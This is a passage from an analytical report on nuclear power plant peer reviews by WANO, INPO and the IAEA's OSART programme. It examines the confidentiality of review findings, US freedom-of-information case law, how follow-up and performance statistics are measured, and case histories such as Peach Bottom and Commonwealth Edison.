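The premise is much weaker for WANO than it used to be. When Pate spoke in 2002, WANO reviews were still voluntary, and the association had spent a decade persuading members to accept them. It had run two pilot reviews in each region in 1992 and 1993 and relied on the hosts to recommend reviews to other members. A promise of secrecy must have made members easier to persuade. Members must now host reviews, so an operator that disliked publication could not simply stop inviting teams. It could still press WANO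 to relax the requirement, and WANO belongs to its members. Some critics called for more openness after the Fukushima accident in 2011, but any such reform would need the support of the companies whose reports would become public.

Wahlström and colleagues also worried about plants using reviews to convince the public that they were safe. This would make the main purpose of the reviews less clear, and could lead to unsound competition between plants or between the organisations that review them. A company might then prefer the reviewer it expected to be more lenient. Governments could already choose between OSART and WANO in a similar way, but they have less to gain from it because WANO's reports are secret.

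### Publicity as a source of pressure

The main positive argument for publication is that it gives a plant a reason to act. Washington thought hosts might be more willing to carry out recommendations if the public could see their record. She also reports a proposal that the IAEA should publicise what poor performers did and failed to do, to influence opinion in states that ignored its advice. This was controversial, probably because the IAEA needs those states to invite it. Washington hoped that as more plants hosted reviews, those that refused would have to explain themselves in public.

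Plant managers can also feel pressure from others in their industry. WANO's members report performance indicators to a central database that other members can see, and Pate called this "highly motivational". Managers wanted to know which quarter of the world's plants theirs ranked in. Those near the bottom looked for better performers and copied their methods, and WANO had to do little beyond running the database. A programme can therefore embarrass its members without making their results public, but only if managers care what other operators think of them.

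On balance, there is a strong case for protecting reviewers' raw notes and the identity of anyone who speaks to them, but a considerably weaker one for keeping final findings secret indefinitely, especially at plants whose operators must host reviews. Nobody has published evidence that would settle how much less openly people would speak to reviewers if WANO released its findings. WANO and its members are best placed to collect that evidence.

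### American law: Critical Mass v. NRC

American courts have considered the secrecy of INPO's reports, but they did not decide whether secrecy makes plants safer. INPO gave the NRC copies of its reports on significant events at nuclear plants, on condition that the agency would not pass them on without INPO's consent. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the campaign group Public Citizen, requested these reports under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives anyone a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. The NRC refused, citing the exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

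At the time, courts used a test from *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974). Commercial information was confidential if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future, or would substantially harm the competitive position of whoever had supplied it. Judges therefore had to predict the effects of release, including whether INPO would stop cooperating, and the case moved between the trial and appeal courts for years.

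In August 1992 the federal appeal court in Washington, D.C. decided *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* in the NRC's favour, by seven votes to four. The majority kept the 1974 test for information that people must give the government. For information they give voluntarily, it created a test that is easier to meet, under which the information is confidential if the supplier would not customarily release it to the public. The agency must prove the supplier's custom, and INPO's reports met the test.

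Critical Mass had objected that the NRC could demand the reports, so an agency and an industry could keep information from the public by agreeing to call its submission voluntary. The majority replied that the Act did not require an agency to use its powers to make as much information public as possible. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who joined the Supreme Court the following year, dissented. She thought the new test left no independent check on whether a supplier's custom of secrecy was reasonable.

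Her objection bears directly on the argument about openness among staff. Under the 1992 test, INPO's reports were confidential because INPO had always kept them confidential. An agency relying on the test did not have to show that publication would make anyone less willing to speak or any plant less safe.

The Supreme Court went further in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), in which a newspaper sought individual shops' food stamp revenue. The Court rejected the requirement of substantial competitive harm. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary. The distinction in *Critical Mass* between voluntary and compulsory submissions therefore now matters much less. INPO's reports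 would appear to pass the new test easily, as would safety reports that an AI developer gave an agency on similar terms.

Congress had made it harder to withhold records. Under a 2016 amendment, an agency may withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York held that the interests protected by this exemption are the supplier's own commercial or financial ones. An agency therefore has to explain how publication would harm the company, and the risk that plant staff would become less open would count only if this would also harm the company's business.

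The NRC may not need an exemption for reports that its staff read at a plant and leave there. The Act covers records that an agency has created or obtained and controls, so the public would probably have no right to a document that the operator keeps in its own office.

### Chernobyl unit 3

WANO has broken its own rule at least once. Unit 3 at Chernobyl, next to the reactor that exploded in 1986, kept producing electricity for years afterwards. Early in Pate's chairmanship, which began in the late 1990s, a WANO team found what he called "some really troublesome situations" there.

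WANO's Governing Board asked the Ukrainian operator to give the IAEA a summary of the report, and decided to inform the nuclear safety representatives of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies. This led Al Gore, the US vice president, to write to Ukraine's president, Leonid Kuchma, to encourage improvements at the reactor. Pate told the NRC that the decision had been difficult for WANO but showed that the board was willing to "step out when necessary". He expected such cases to be rare.

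The episode shows that private findings could reach a head of state when WANO's board thought them serious enough. Pate did not say what the team had found, how the operator reacted or whether the plant corrected the problems. Unit 3's permanent shutdown in December 2000 is not evidence that the disclosure worked, because Ukraine had already agreed with the G7 in 1995 to close Chernobyl by 2000.

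The board chose its audience carefully. By Pate's account, it approached an international agency and governments with influence over Ukraine, and he did not mention any public announcement. The board itself told the G7 about the problem but left the operator to hand over the summary. It was using its judgement in a particular case, and Pate described no written threshold that would oblige WANO to warn anyone the next time.

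The aftermath is some evidence against the fear that any disclosure would drive hosts away. The board that broke confidentiality had three members from each of WANO's four regional centres, including Moscow, so operators across the world had representatives who knew about the disclosure. Yet by May 2002, when hosting was still voluntary, WANO had completed or scheduled reviews at 93 percent of the world's plants. Members may have reasoned that WANO would never do the same to them, since few plants were as notorious as Chernobyl. The figure does not show how they would have reacted if WANO had published every report.

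### INPO's letter to Commonwealth Edison

Pate told the story of Chernobyl in answer to a question from McGaffigan about Commonwealth Edison, an Illinois utility with several nuclear plants. McGaffigan recalled that the company had stopped listening to criticism. INPO sent a letter to its board in about 1998. McGaffigan said INPO had "published" this letter despite its confidentiality rules, and asked whether WANO might ever do the same to one of its members.

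According to McGaffigan, the letter had a profound and positive effect, whereas the NRC's watch lists of troubled plants had never really got the company's attention. This suggests that publicity alone doesn't make criticism effective, since the watch lists were also public and the NRC could order a shutdown. The letter was different because it came from the industry's own organisation and went to the directors, who could replace the company's managers.

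Pate was more modest when another commissioner returned to the subject. He said INPO had struggled with the company for a long time and there had been no abrupt change. It had "just pushed harder" on a problem that had worried several people for years. He also stressed that he had not meant to suggest the situation was as serious as Chernobyl.

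## Follow-up counts and performance statistics

Commonwealth Edison is only one company, and both men who described INPO's letter had been involved in dealing with it. Statistics that cover many plants are harder to cherry-pick. The IAEA counts how many OSART findings hosts have dealt with by the follow-up visit, and WANO collects performance indicators from almost every reactor in the world. Both sets of figures look very good, but it is much less clear how much the reviews contributed.

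### How many OSART findings hosts resolve

The IAEA analysed 35 follow-up visits from 2012 to 2018 and found that hosts had resolved or were making satisfactory progress on over 95% of the findings. In a longer IAEA count of 93 visits from 2001 to 2018, the figure was over 97%. The two counts overlap, so they aren't independent evidence.

These percentages combine findings that the host has fully resolved with findings that the reviewers expect it to resolve within a reasonable time. The IAEA's *OSART Mission Highlights 2016-2018*, a working document that agency staff drafted with outside consultants, reports the two groups separately for 14 follow-up visits, which covered 228 findings.

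| Grade at the follow-up visit, 2016–2018 | All findings | Recommendations | Suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 52% | 47% | 55% |
| Satisfactory progress | 46% | 51% | 43% |
| Insufficient progress | 2% | about 2% | about 2% |

Hosts had therefore finished only about half of the work. They had finished a smaller share of the recommendations, which the IAEA thought reasonable because recommendations are generally more significant and can take longer.

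A plant with 20 findings might, by the time the team returns, have resolved 11, made satisfactory progress on eight and made no progress on one. The IAEA would count 19 of the 20, or 95%, as resolved or progressing, but the plant has finished only 55%. The unfinished ones may also be the hardest. Each finding counts once, however much it matters. The 2016–2018 missions found that one plant did not sufficiently document its alcohol and drug tests, and that two plants' guidelines for severe accidents did not cover cases such as an accident in a spent fuel pool. A plant with both problems could fix the documentation, leave the guidelines for later and still have a good percentage.

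Resolving half of the findings in about 18 months is still respectable, since a finding counts as resolved only if the plant has dealt with the root cause. But when the IAEA announced the 95% figure, it said operators "act promptly" on findings, which is generous if the 2016–2018 split is typical.

### Who does the grading

The IAEA runs the missions, leads the follow-up visits, awards the grades and publishes the totals. Its *Highlights* concluded that the results "demonstrated the effectiveness of the OSART service". The follow-up team usually includes people from the original mission, who know the plant but are also judging whether their own advice worked. The host has paid for both visits, so the team might find it awkward to report too little progress. There is no sign that the grades are dishonest, but nobody outside the programme checks them.

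Teams withdrew none of the 228 findings, so hosts did not improve their results by persuading teams to drop awkward ones after the mission. However, the IAEA tells its teams to make recommendations "specific, realistic and designed to result in tangible improvements". This is sensible advice, because a nearly impossible recommendation would help the plant less, but it also means that a high completion rate partly reflects how teams choose and word their findings.

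The percentage is so close to its maximum that it is little use for comparing plants. If nearly every plant scores above 90%, readers can't tell from the figure which plants transformed themselves and which did just enough to satisfy the reviewers. The share of issues fully resolved would be more informative, especially if the IAEA published it for each plant.

The number of findings is also hard to interpret. Teams made 248 recommendations and suggestions at the 15 plants they reviewed in 2016–2018, or about 16.5 per plant. The IAEA attributed the lower number of issues to plants applying its standards more fully. That may be right, but the count would also change if teams grouped their observations differently. The agency also noticed that missions with many findings recorded few good practices, and suggested this might show that teams had understood the plant as a whole. It could equally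 mean that reviewers form a general impression early and that it influences everything else they write.

### Which plants the count leaves out

The host decides whether to invite the team back, and the IAEA says that hosts "generally" do. According to a later edition of the IAEA brochure, there had been 213 missions and 156 follow-up visits by May 2022, a difference of 57. Most of the missing visits probably have innocent explanations. At least 23 missions took place before 1988, and follow-up visits only became standard in 1989. Some of the latest missions were too recent to have had a follow-up. Poland and the Philippines never operated the plants that their missions visited, so a returning team would have had little to review.

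Other gaps are harder to explain. Pakistan had hosted six missions and two follow-up visits by May 2022. The list showed no follow-up visits for the United Arab Emirates, which hosted a mission in 2017, or for Iran, which hosted one in 2018. The pandemic may have delayed some visits, and a missing visit doesn't prove that a plant ignored its findings. But a host that has done little has a reason not to ask for a progress check. If one host in ten never invited the team back and had fixed nothing, a rate of 97% at the other nine would be only about 87% across all ten.

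Hosts also choose which plants get a mission. In 1991, *Nuclear Power Plant Safety Issues*, a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, found that OSART teams had visited 61 of the world's 412 operating reactors, about 15%, and that the host country picked the reactor. GAO complained that only 13 of the 61 Soviet-designed reactors had been reviewed. That share, 21%, was higher than for reactors in general, so governments were not simply steering teams away from Soviet designs. But in 1993 GAO's *Nuclear nonproliferation and safety* concluded that the programme had not been fully effective, because it was voluntary and states had not requested reviews of all the reactors with serious problems. GAO wanted the IAEA to have more say in choosing reactors and to follow up its advice routinely. Follow-up visits have since become common, but governments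 still choose the plants.

The 95% therefore describes plants whose governments wanted a review and whose managers were willing to have the team back. Such plants are probably more receptive to advice than average, so the figure is a poor guide to what would happen at a plant that was forced to accept a mission.

### Whether the plants would have changed anyway

Even if a finding at a typical plant were graded perfectly, we would not know what the plant would have done without the review. Plants have their own programmes for correcting faults, and a review team may well report a weakness that managers already planned to fix. At Borssele, for instance, one reorganisation was already under way.

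The self-assessments that plants write before a mission could help show how much the mission contributed to later fixes. Researchers could compare the weaknesses that a plant listed itself with those that only the visitors noticed. If a plant resolved weaknesses that only the visitors had noticed, it probably needed someone to point them out. If most of the resolved findings were already on the plant's own list, the mission may have added urgency but told the plant little it didn't know.

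The IAEA's percentages can't show whether findings rated "satisfactory progress" were ever resolved. A researcher could look for evidence in OSMIR, the IAEA's database of mission results, which has been open to member states since 1996 and sorts results by review area and topic. The 213 missions went to only 119 plants, so many plants have had more than one. For each finding from an early mission, the researcher could check whether a later team at the same plant reported something similar.

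Borssele's long trouble with radiation protection suggests that the exercise would be worthwhile, as does a finding from the 2016–2018 missions. At five of the 15 plants, teams reported that staff did not always define corrective actions adequately, or carry them out soon enough, to stop events from recurring. When a team grades an issue "satisfactory progress", it is trusting the plant to do both. Different teams describe the same problem differently, and the database omits missions whose reports remain restricted, but the method would still be a better test of lasting change than a percentage from a single return visit.

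### WANO's performance indicators and index

The follow-up count measures whether plants do what reviewers advise, while WANO's indicators come closer to measuring how well plants run. According to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, WANO's governors approved the indicator programme in April 1990, nearly two years before the first pilot peer review. The figures therefore begin before the reviews, which makes them useful for studying what the reviews changed.

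In May 2002, Zack Pate showed the US regulator worldwide trends for several indicators and described favourable trends over the decade. The indicators included unit capability factor, the share of a reactor's maximum output that it was able to supply; unplanned capability loss factor, the share it lost to unexpected shutdowns and faults; collective radiation exposure, the total dose to everyone who works at the plant; and a measure of industrial accidents.

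WANO also combines its indicators into an index with a maximum score of 100. Pate told the NRC that the index weighted some indicators more heavily than others and was built in basically the same way as INPO's. A plant earns points for each indicator up to a fixed maximum. If radiation exposure is worth ten points and a plant earns all ten once its dose falls below a certain level, a plant just above that level can gain almost nothing by cutting its dose further, while a plant far above it can gain up to ten points. Scores therefore tend to bunch near the top as an industry improves, and weak plants have the most room to rise.

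The weak plants did improve, with the index for the lowest quarter of the world's reactors rising from 42.5 in 1990 to 78.9 in 2001. Pate hoped it would soon reach double its 1990 value. He did not say whether the figure was the average for that quarter or the score at its upper edge. Either way, the improvement is large, and it is the most impressive figure anyone has offered for the period when WANO introduced peer reviews. A serious accident is most likely at a weak plant, so progress there matters more than another point or two at the best plants.

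### The figures since 2001

Pate gave the 2001 score in a public meeting, but WANO's database is for its members, so outsiders see the index only occasionally. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), a paper by the American industry's trade association, includes charts of both the WANO and the INPO index. Some operators report their own scores. OPG's *2025 Nuclear Benchmarking Report* (2025), from the company that runs the Darlington and Pickering plants in Canada, says that both plants earned the maximum index points for radiation exposure in 2024, so neither can now improve its index by reducing doses.

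Peter Prozesky, who became WANO's chief executive in 2016, told Nuclear Engineering International that performance on the key indicators had improved steadily since WANO began and that most of the industry was at its target levels. His claim is much vaguer than Pate's, and he did not single out the lowest quarter.

The nearest public substitute is the capacity factor, the share of their maximum output that reactors produce. World Nuclear Association's *Global Nuclear Industry Performance* shows that it has been high since 2000 and rose from 80.4% in 2022 to 81.5% in 2023. The industry body's *Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high for second year running* (2026) gives its latest figure, 83.7% for 2025. These are worldwide averages, so they could hide a group of plants that is getting worse. They also measure electricity output, which can stay high while a plant's safety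 margins shrink.

One would expect a plateau by now. NRC commissioner Nils Diaz remarked in 2002 that the curves were already flattening, and Pate agreed. Once most plants are near the maximum, the index can still show a decline but can't show much further progress. This may be one reason WANO now tracks many more indicators. The news agency NucNet reports that WANO collects about 60 every quarter, including the size of maintenance backlogs, and that its new monitoring system covered more than 400 reactors by the end of 2025. A growing backlog can reveal trouble before output falls or anyone is hurt.

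### Whether to trust self-reported numbers

WANO relies on plants to report their own figures. In 2002, Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, questioned Pate just after returning from a meeting of the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Foreign regulators had asked Meserve so much about performance indicators that he came away with a clear impression that some of them suspected operators of manipulating the figures.

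Pate replied that WANO compared plants with one another and looked for figures that made no sense, and that review teams checked the data from time to time. WANO had found errors but, as far as he knew, no deliberate misreporting. Meserve had similar confidence in the figures that American plants sent to the NRC. These assurances are only partly reassuring, because such checks would tend to miss careful manipulation, and managers have a reason to manipulate figures that their colleagues elsewhere can see.

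The risk of false reporting varies between indicators. An operator can hardly hide an unplanned shutdown from the electricity grid, but someone has to judge whether a worker's injury was serious enough to count. Since capability and unplanned losses are among the harder figures to fake, false reporting probably explains little of the rise in the index.

Honestly reported figures can also mislead. Greta Dicus, another commissioner, pointed out that collective dose depends on how many people a plant monitors as well as on how well it protects them. Pate admitted that he hadn't seriously thought about this. His impression was that staff numbers had changed little outside the United States, so the fall in dose mostly reflected better protection. He may well have been right, but it is odd that he had only an impression to offer when he headed the organisation that collected the data.

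A plant could also score well by running a reactor when it should be shut down. Before Pate visited Armenia, which had brownouts whenever its single working reactor was off, he feared that the staff would keep it running regardless of the risk. He left convinced that their sense of responsibility had made them more careful. The index would be the same in either case, at least until something went wrong.

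The indicators also don't cover everything that makes a plant safe. A reactor can run smoothly for years with a design fault that nobody has noticed. Several American plants, most famously Millstone in Connecticut, shut down for long periods in the 1990s because of problems with their design basis, although INPO had been evaluating American plants since its early years. Pate conceded in 2002 that WANO's own reviews examined the design basis only minimally.

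### Other explanations for the rise

Some of the rise from 42.5 to 78.9 may have come from changes in which reactors the index covered. Suppose the bottom 25 reactors in a hypothetical industry of 100 average 42.5 points. If the five worst, which average 20, close down, the bottom quarter of the remaining 95 is about 24 reactors, including the 20 survivors and four that used to be just above the cutoff. If those four score 60 each, the new average is about 50, an increase of more than seven points even though no reactor has improved.

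More reactors also reported their data. Pate's slide showed 373 units in 1990 and 428 in 2001, though he had earlier said "about 350" for 1990. In the invented industry, the same growth would add about 15 reactors to the original 100. If all 15 are good performers, the bottom quarter grows to 29 and takes in four better reactors, which raises its average by only two or three points. If the late reporters were poor performers, they would have pulled the average down, and the true improvement would be larger than the figures show.

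With these made-up numbers, closures and new reporters together explain perhaps ten points of a rise of more than 36. Closures concentrated among the worst reactors could explain considerably more, but it would take extreme assumptions to explain the whole rise this way. Most of it was probably real improvement at plants that kept running, and it is harder to tell what caused that improvement.

Regulators and new equipment both contributed, and their effects are often hard to separate. By 2002 American plants were doing more of their maintenance while the reactor was running, which shortened shutdowns but could take two important systems out of service at once. Edward McGaffigan described a rule that required plants to track this risk. He had visited the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin, where a computerised risk monitor warned planners when two jobs that seemed harmless separately would be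 dangerous together. Such a tool can make a plant safer and more productive, and would probably raise the plant's index score with or without a peer review. Pate said the technology was spreading to other countries.

Companies also had commercial reasons to improve. Plants' capability rose by about nine percent over the period, which Pate equated to adding well over 40 reactors. A company would want the extra electricity even if it did not care about reviewers' opinions, particularly once it had to compete for customers.

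WANO shared performance indicators as well as running peer reviews. If the indicators motivated managers as strongly as Pate believed, WANO could deserve much of the credit for the rise even if its reviews achieved very little.

Reviews only became an established programme in about 1995, and by 2000 WANO had reviewed 62% of the world's plants, so many plants spent most of the decade without one. If the index rose as fast between 1990 and 1994 as it did afterwards, something other than the reviews was driving much of the rise. The case for the reviews would be a good deal stronger if the rise sped up after 1995, mainly at plants that had just had a review. WANO has the yearly scores that would show this, but Pate read out only the first and the last.

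### Studies of American plants

Economists have tried to separate some of these causes in the United States, where almost half of the reactors passed from regulated utilities to independent companies that sold power in competitive markets. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), associated deregulation and consolidated ownership with a 10 percent increase in operating efficiency, due mainly to fewer and shorter reactor outages. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared changes in several safety measures at reactors that were sold and at reactors that were not. Safety did not deteriorate after the sales, and on some measures it improved.

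Most of these sales happened too late to explain much of the rise in WANO's index before 2001, and they affected only one country. But the two studies show that a change of owner can improve the kind of numbers that go into the index, so any estimate of what reviews achieve has to account for changes of ownership.

Neither study isolates the effect of INPO's evaluations. Hausman subtracts the change at unsold reactors from the change at sold ones, but INPO evaluated both groups, so any benefit it brought to all American plants cancels out. Any study of INPO that compares American reactors with each other has the same problem, because INPO evaluated them all.

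### The missing comparison group

WANO now has the same problem worldwide, because researchers have no unreviewed plants to compare with reviewed ones. It aimed to review every plant by 2005, and in February 2010 it told its members that every commercial nuclear plant had received a review. New plants have a review before they start up.

Some plants were still waiting for their first review during much of the period between 1992 and 2010, so researchers could use the order of first reviews to estimate the effect of a review. Suppose one group of plants had its first review in 1996, and its average index score rose from 60 in 1995 to 72 in 1999. Another group had no review until 2001, and its average rose from 60 to 68 over the same four years. The second group's eight-point gain reflects whatever was improving plants in general, such as better equipment and shared indicators. The other four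 points of the first group's gain are an estimate of what the review added. Researchers would do the same for each year's newly reviewed plants, always comparing them with plants still waiting for a review.

The estimate would depend on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate. Reviews were voluntary at the time, and keen managers probably volunteered first, so their plants might have improved faster anyway. Researchers could check this by comparing the two groups in the years before the first review. If the early volunteers were already improving faster, the four points would overstate the effect of the reviews.

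Other problems would make the effect look smaller than it was. Plants start to improve while they prepare for a review, and reviewers take ideas home to plants that have not yet had one, so plants still waiting for a review would already be getting some of the benefit. A first WANO review was also only a modest change for the many plants that were used to similar scrutiny. INPO evaluated American plants every two years, and Pate said that Électricité de France and the German utilities ran their own peer reviews. The best evidence would come from countries without such reviews, although some of them were also receiving OSART missions.

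Outsiders would need WANO's help to do this study, because it requires each plant's scores and the date of its first review. WANO could also run a cleaner test now by randomly choosing which plants to review a year early and which to review later than planned. Its quarterly data would then show whether indicators such as maintenance backlogs improved sooner at the plants reviewed first. This would measure the value of having one more review a little earlier, not whether peer review works at all, but WANO could have an answer within a few years.

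## Field studies and insiders' accounts: why operators follow advice

WANO does not appear to have run such an experiment, so most of what outsiders know about why managers act on advice they could ignore comes from people inside the industry. The fullest study is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a book about INPO by Joseph Rees, an American scholar of regulation. It draws on industry documents and interviews with people at INPO, the power companies and the NRC.

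### Why one operator cares about another

The idea in Rees's title was already common among nuclear executives. Bill Lee, the president of Duke Power, said Three Mile Island had made utilities realise that "we're all held hostage by the performance of the weakest among us". According to NEI Insight (1999), a publication of the American industry's trade association, Lee also thought the accident had shown that a plant could comply with regulations without being safe. If so, good operators could not rely on the regulator to protect them from bad ones.

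An accident can turn the public against the whole industry and lead the regulator to impose new requirements on companies that did nothing wrong. In the United States, the operators of all the other reactors must also help pay under the Price-Anderson Act if the damage exceeds the plant's own liability insurance.

Because the companies share the risk of an accident, they all want the weakest plants to improve, but each is tempted to leave the work to somebody else. Suppose an accident at a badly run plant would cost each of 50 other companies $200 million, and pressure on the plant's managers would reduce the chance of an accident by one percentage point. That pressure is worth $2 million to each company and $100 million to all of them together. If it costs $10 million to apply, no company would pay for it alone, but they would all gain by splitting the cost. INPO gave them a way to do that.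 And because the criticism came from a common institution, a struggling company could less easily dismiss it as an attack by a rival.

### Ratings in front of other chief executives

Rees found that INPO's ratings worked largely through embarrassment. At a closed annual meeting of chief executives, Zack Pate, then INPO's president, showed each company's ratings by name, starting with praise for the best and working down to the worst. A chief executive might dismiss a critical report as the work of engineers who didn't understand the business, but that was much harder to do in front of others who ran the same kind of business and had better ratings.

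The American industry was small enough for this to work. It had only a few dozen companies, and their leaders knew they would meet again the following year. Many of INPO's staff had served in the US Navy's nuclear programme and brought its exacting standards with them. Rees called this system "communitarian regulation", in which members share an idea of how a responsible operator behaves and put pressure on anyone who falls short.

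Interviews can show what executives felt, but not that plants became safer as a result. An executive may remember a humiliating meeting and forget the new equipment that arrived the same year. INPO's staff had an incentive to believe that their work mattered, and companies that quietly ignored INPO had little reason to say so. Even an executive who dreaded the meeting might have worked more on improving the rating than on improving the plant. Rees also had no similar country without an INPO for comparison.

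Critics of the industry have supported the insiders' claim that reviewers find problems that regulators don't report. In 1993 the Critical Mass Energy Project, which had lost its court case over INPO's documents the year before, compared secret INPO reports with public NRC ones. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*, the group concluded that INPO had found a range of operational problems that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor made public. Some of these may have been too minor for a regulator, since INPO looks for more than compliance.

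### Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, is an unusually well-documented case because a private letter from Pate to the directors of its owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, is now in the NRC's public files. In the letter, dated 11 January 1988, INPO listed more than 30 events in its dealings with the company.

In December 1984 INPO reviewed the plant, found that its performance was declining, and told the company's two top executives that it was concerned about supervision, accountability and "culture". Reviewers returned a year later, sooner than normal, and gave the plant a 5, the lowest rating. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", and INPO sent another letter because the company's managers had been so defensive at the exit meeting. In April 1986 a small team came to check on progress, and Pate met the two executives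 privately. After another review that autumn, INPO raised the rating to 4.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The company's investigators heard allegations that nearly all the control-room operators had slept or been inattentive in the preceding months. Some had played video games. Pate's list doesn't mention any INPO reviewer noticing this, and INPO had improved the plant's rating less than five months before the shutdown. Operators are unlikely to fall asleep in front of reviewers they expect. But by January 1986 INPO had seen signs of the underlying problem, including poor staff attitudes. The NRC was less consistent. In June 1986 it severely criticised the company's management, but according to Three Mile Island Alert, a Pennsylvania watchdog group, it also said the plant's staff had a positive attitude towards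 safety.

After the shutdown, INPO took its criticism to the directors. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the board that the company's recovery plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that any changes were "not likely to be sustained" because head office had not changed. The chief operating officer disagreed and said that a consultancy had found the problems were confined to the plant. The next day the consultancy's president told Pate that the problems began at head office, and that the company's leaders had known for weeks that this was the firm's view.

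INPO gave the plant another 5 after a review in September. At the exit meeting in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why INPO was raising all these problems when the company had just reorganised. Pate thought a reorganisation solved little if it only moved the same people into new positions. He wrote to the committee in January with a list of recommendations.

Philadelphia Electric's president, John Austin, forwarded Pate's letter to the NRC on 29 January 1988 and wrote in a covering note that it raised "no new substantive issues". Austin resigned five days later. Lee Everett, the chairman and chief executive, retired on 13 April. Three Mile Island Alert describes Everett's departure as a direct result of INPO's criticism. The group is very critical of the plant and has little reason to flatter the industry's own reviewers, so its judgement is more credible than INPO's would be.

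But the company was also under pressure from elsewhere. The shutdown was costing it about $5 million a month in replacement electricity. The FBI had discovered a drug ring at the plant, and two weeks after Pate's letter the governor of Pennsylvania petitioned the NRC for public hearings on the company's management. INPO had been criticising the same weaknesses since 1984, and both executives had kept their jobs. Most plausibly, INPO's letter helped to remove them, but only after the NRC had made it very expensive to carry on as before.

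Philadelphia Electric Company eventually accepted much of INPO's diagnosis. Its restart plan listed a lack of adequate leadership and management first among four root causes of the plant's decline. The NRC noted that the company produced a comprehensive response only in April 1988, after "considerable prodding" by the agency and other outside organisations. The commissioners approved the restart in April 1989, more than two years after the shutdown.

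### The date of the Commonwealth Edison letter

Edward McGaffigan recalled that INPO wrote to the board of Commonwealth Edison (ComEd) in about 1998. He may have been right about the letter, but INPO had taken its concerns to the directors well before then. *NGG Strategic Reform Initiatives* (1998), a plan for ComEd's nuclear division that the company sent to the NRC that January, mentions that INPO briefed the board in March 1996 and September 1997. ComEd told the NRC that the plan's 13 initiatives and its earlier commitments to the agency covered the general problems INPO had raised at those briefings.

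This is better evidence of INPO's influence than a commissioner's memory, because the company wrote it at the time. It also fits better with Pate's account, in which INPO gradually pushed harder, than with the idea that one letter transformed the company.

As at Peach Bottom, the regulator was also putting pressure on the company. In January 1997 the NRC put two of Commonwealth Edison's plants, LaSalle and Zion, back on its watch list and formally demanded to know why it should trust the company to run six nuclear stations. Commonwealth Edison replied in March that many of its improvements had begun in 1996. If so, INPO's first briefing may have been a cause, but a company in trouble with its regulator has an obvious reason to say it had already started to improve. The formal demand evidently got the company's attention, whatever effect the watch list had.

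In January 1998, Commonwealth Edison promised to address INPO's concerns about its Zion plant through a plan to restart it. By June, when the NRC met the company to discuss its progress, Commonwealth Edison had new leaders and was closing Zion permanently.

### The regulator and the insurer behind INPO

Rees argued that INPO's ability to persuade operators depended on the NRC. INPO could not close a reactor, but executives knew that the NRC could, and that it might act on problems they left alone. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), the agency closed Peach Bottom because it no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely. A company spokesman later estimated that the shutdown had cost $300 million, a far worse outcome for an operator than being warned at an embarrassing meeting with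 INPO.

INPO's ratings can also affect what a company pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the companies it covers, pays for damage to plants and for some of the cost of long shutdowns. It requires its American policyholders to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. A poor rating can therefore cost a company money even if it doesn't embarrass the chief executive. NEIL's members also have a financial interest in one another's plants, because a large claim by one member reduces the funds they all own.

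INPO's advice is therefore voluntary only in the sense that a company can reject a particular recommendation. The company can't easily leave INPO, and both its insurer and its regulator may learn that INPO thinks badly of it. Rees's evidence concerns advice backed by these powers, so we can learn much less from it about how managers would respond to advice without them.

### What WANO lacked

WANO copied INPO's review method but could not reproduce the conditions INPO works under. All of INPO's American members answer to the NRC, whereas WANO's members answer to many different regulators, some of them weak. WANO has no worldwide equivalent of INPO's link with the insurer NEIL. WANO's ratings were optional in 2002, so it could not have ranked every chief executive in front of the others.

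WANO's general meetings were also less suited to shaming anyone. They took place only every two years, and Pate told the NRC that nearly 350 delegates from 32 countries had attended the one in Seoul in March 2002. A manager from a state-owned company in one country may care little what an executive from another thinks, especially if they need an interpreter to talk. WANO's smaller regional boards and its shared database of performance indicators were probably better sources of peer pressure.

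INPO's last resort was to bypass the managers and appeal to the directors. Doing so might achieve little where the government owns the plant and the directors are officials who need its electricity. For Chernobyl's unit 3, WANO's board turned to foreign governments instead.

WANO also offered less practical help than INPO. When an American plant was in difficulty, INPO and its members sent people to work there, as they were doing at the Cooper plant in Nebraska in 2002. Pate said WANO did little of this because each region had to find helpers who shared the plant's language and culture. Without such help, a manager who accepts a criticism may still not know how to fix the problem.

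### Three benefits of a review

At the same meeting, Pate named three major benefits of a peer review: the work a plant does to prepare, which WANO sometimes thought was "about half the benefit"; the improvements the review suggests; and the fresh ideas reviewers take home. The estimate of half was only an impression, but if it is even roughly right, any count of what hosts do about their findings misses much of what reviews achieve.

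The third benefit is that reviewers can copy the host's better practices at their own plants, even if the host ignores every finding. Pate described a review of Loviisa, a Russian-designed plant in Finland, by a team of about 16. Nine came from WANO's Moscow region, four or five from elsewhere in Europe, two from the Atlanta region and one from the Tokyo region. American plants had begun to benefit in the same way. By 2002 about a quarter of their evaluations were WANO reviews, with several foreigners on each team.

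Reviewers can learn from a plant even if its regulator is weak, so this benefit should largely persist in countries without INPO's kind of pressure. Preparation is less certain to help there, because a plant will prepare seriously only if its managers care what the reviewers think.

### Weaknesses in the method

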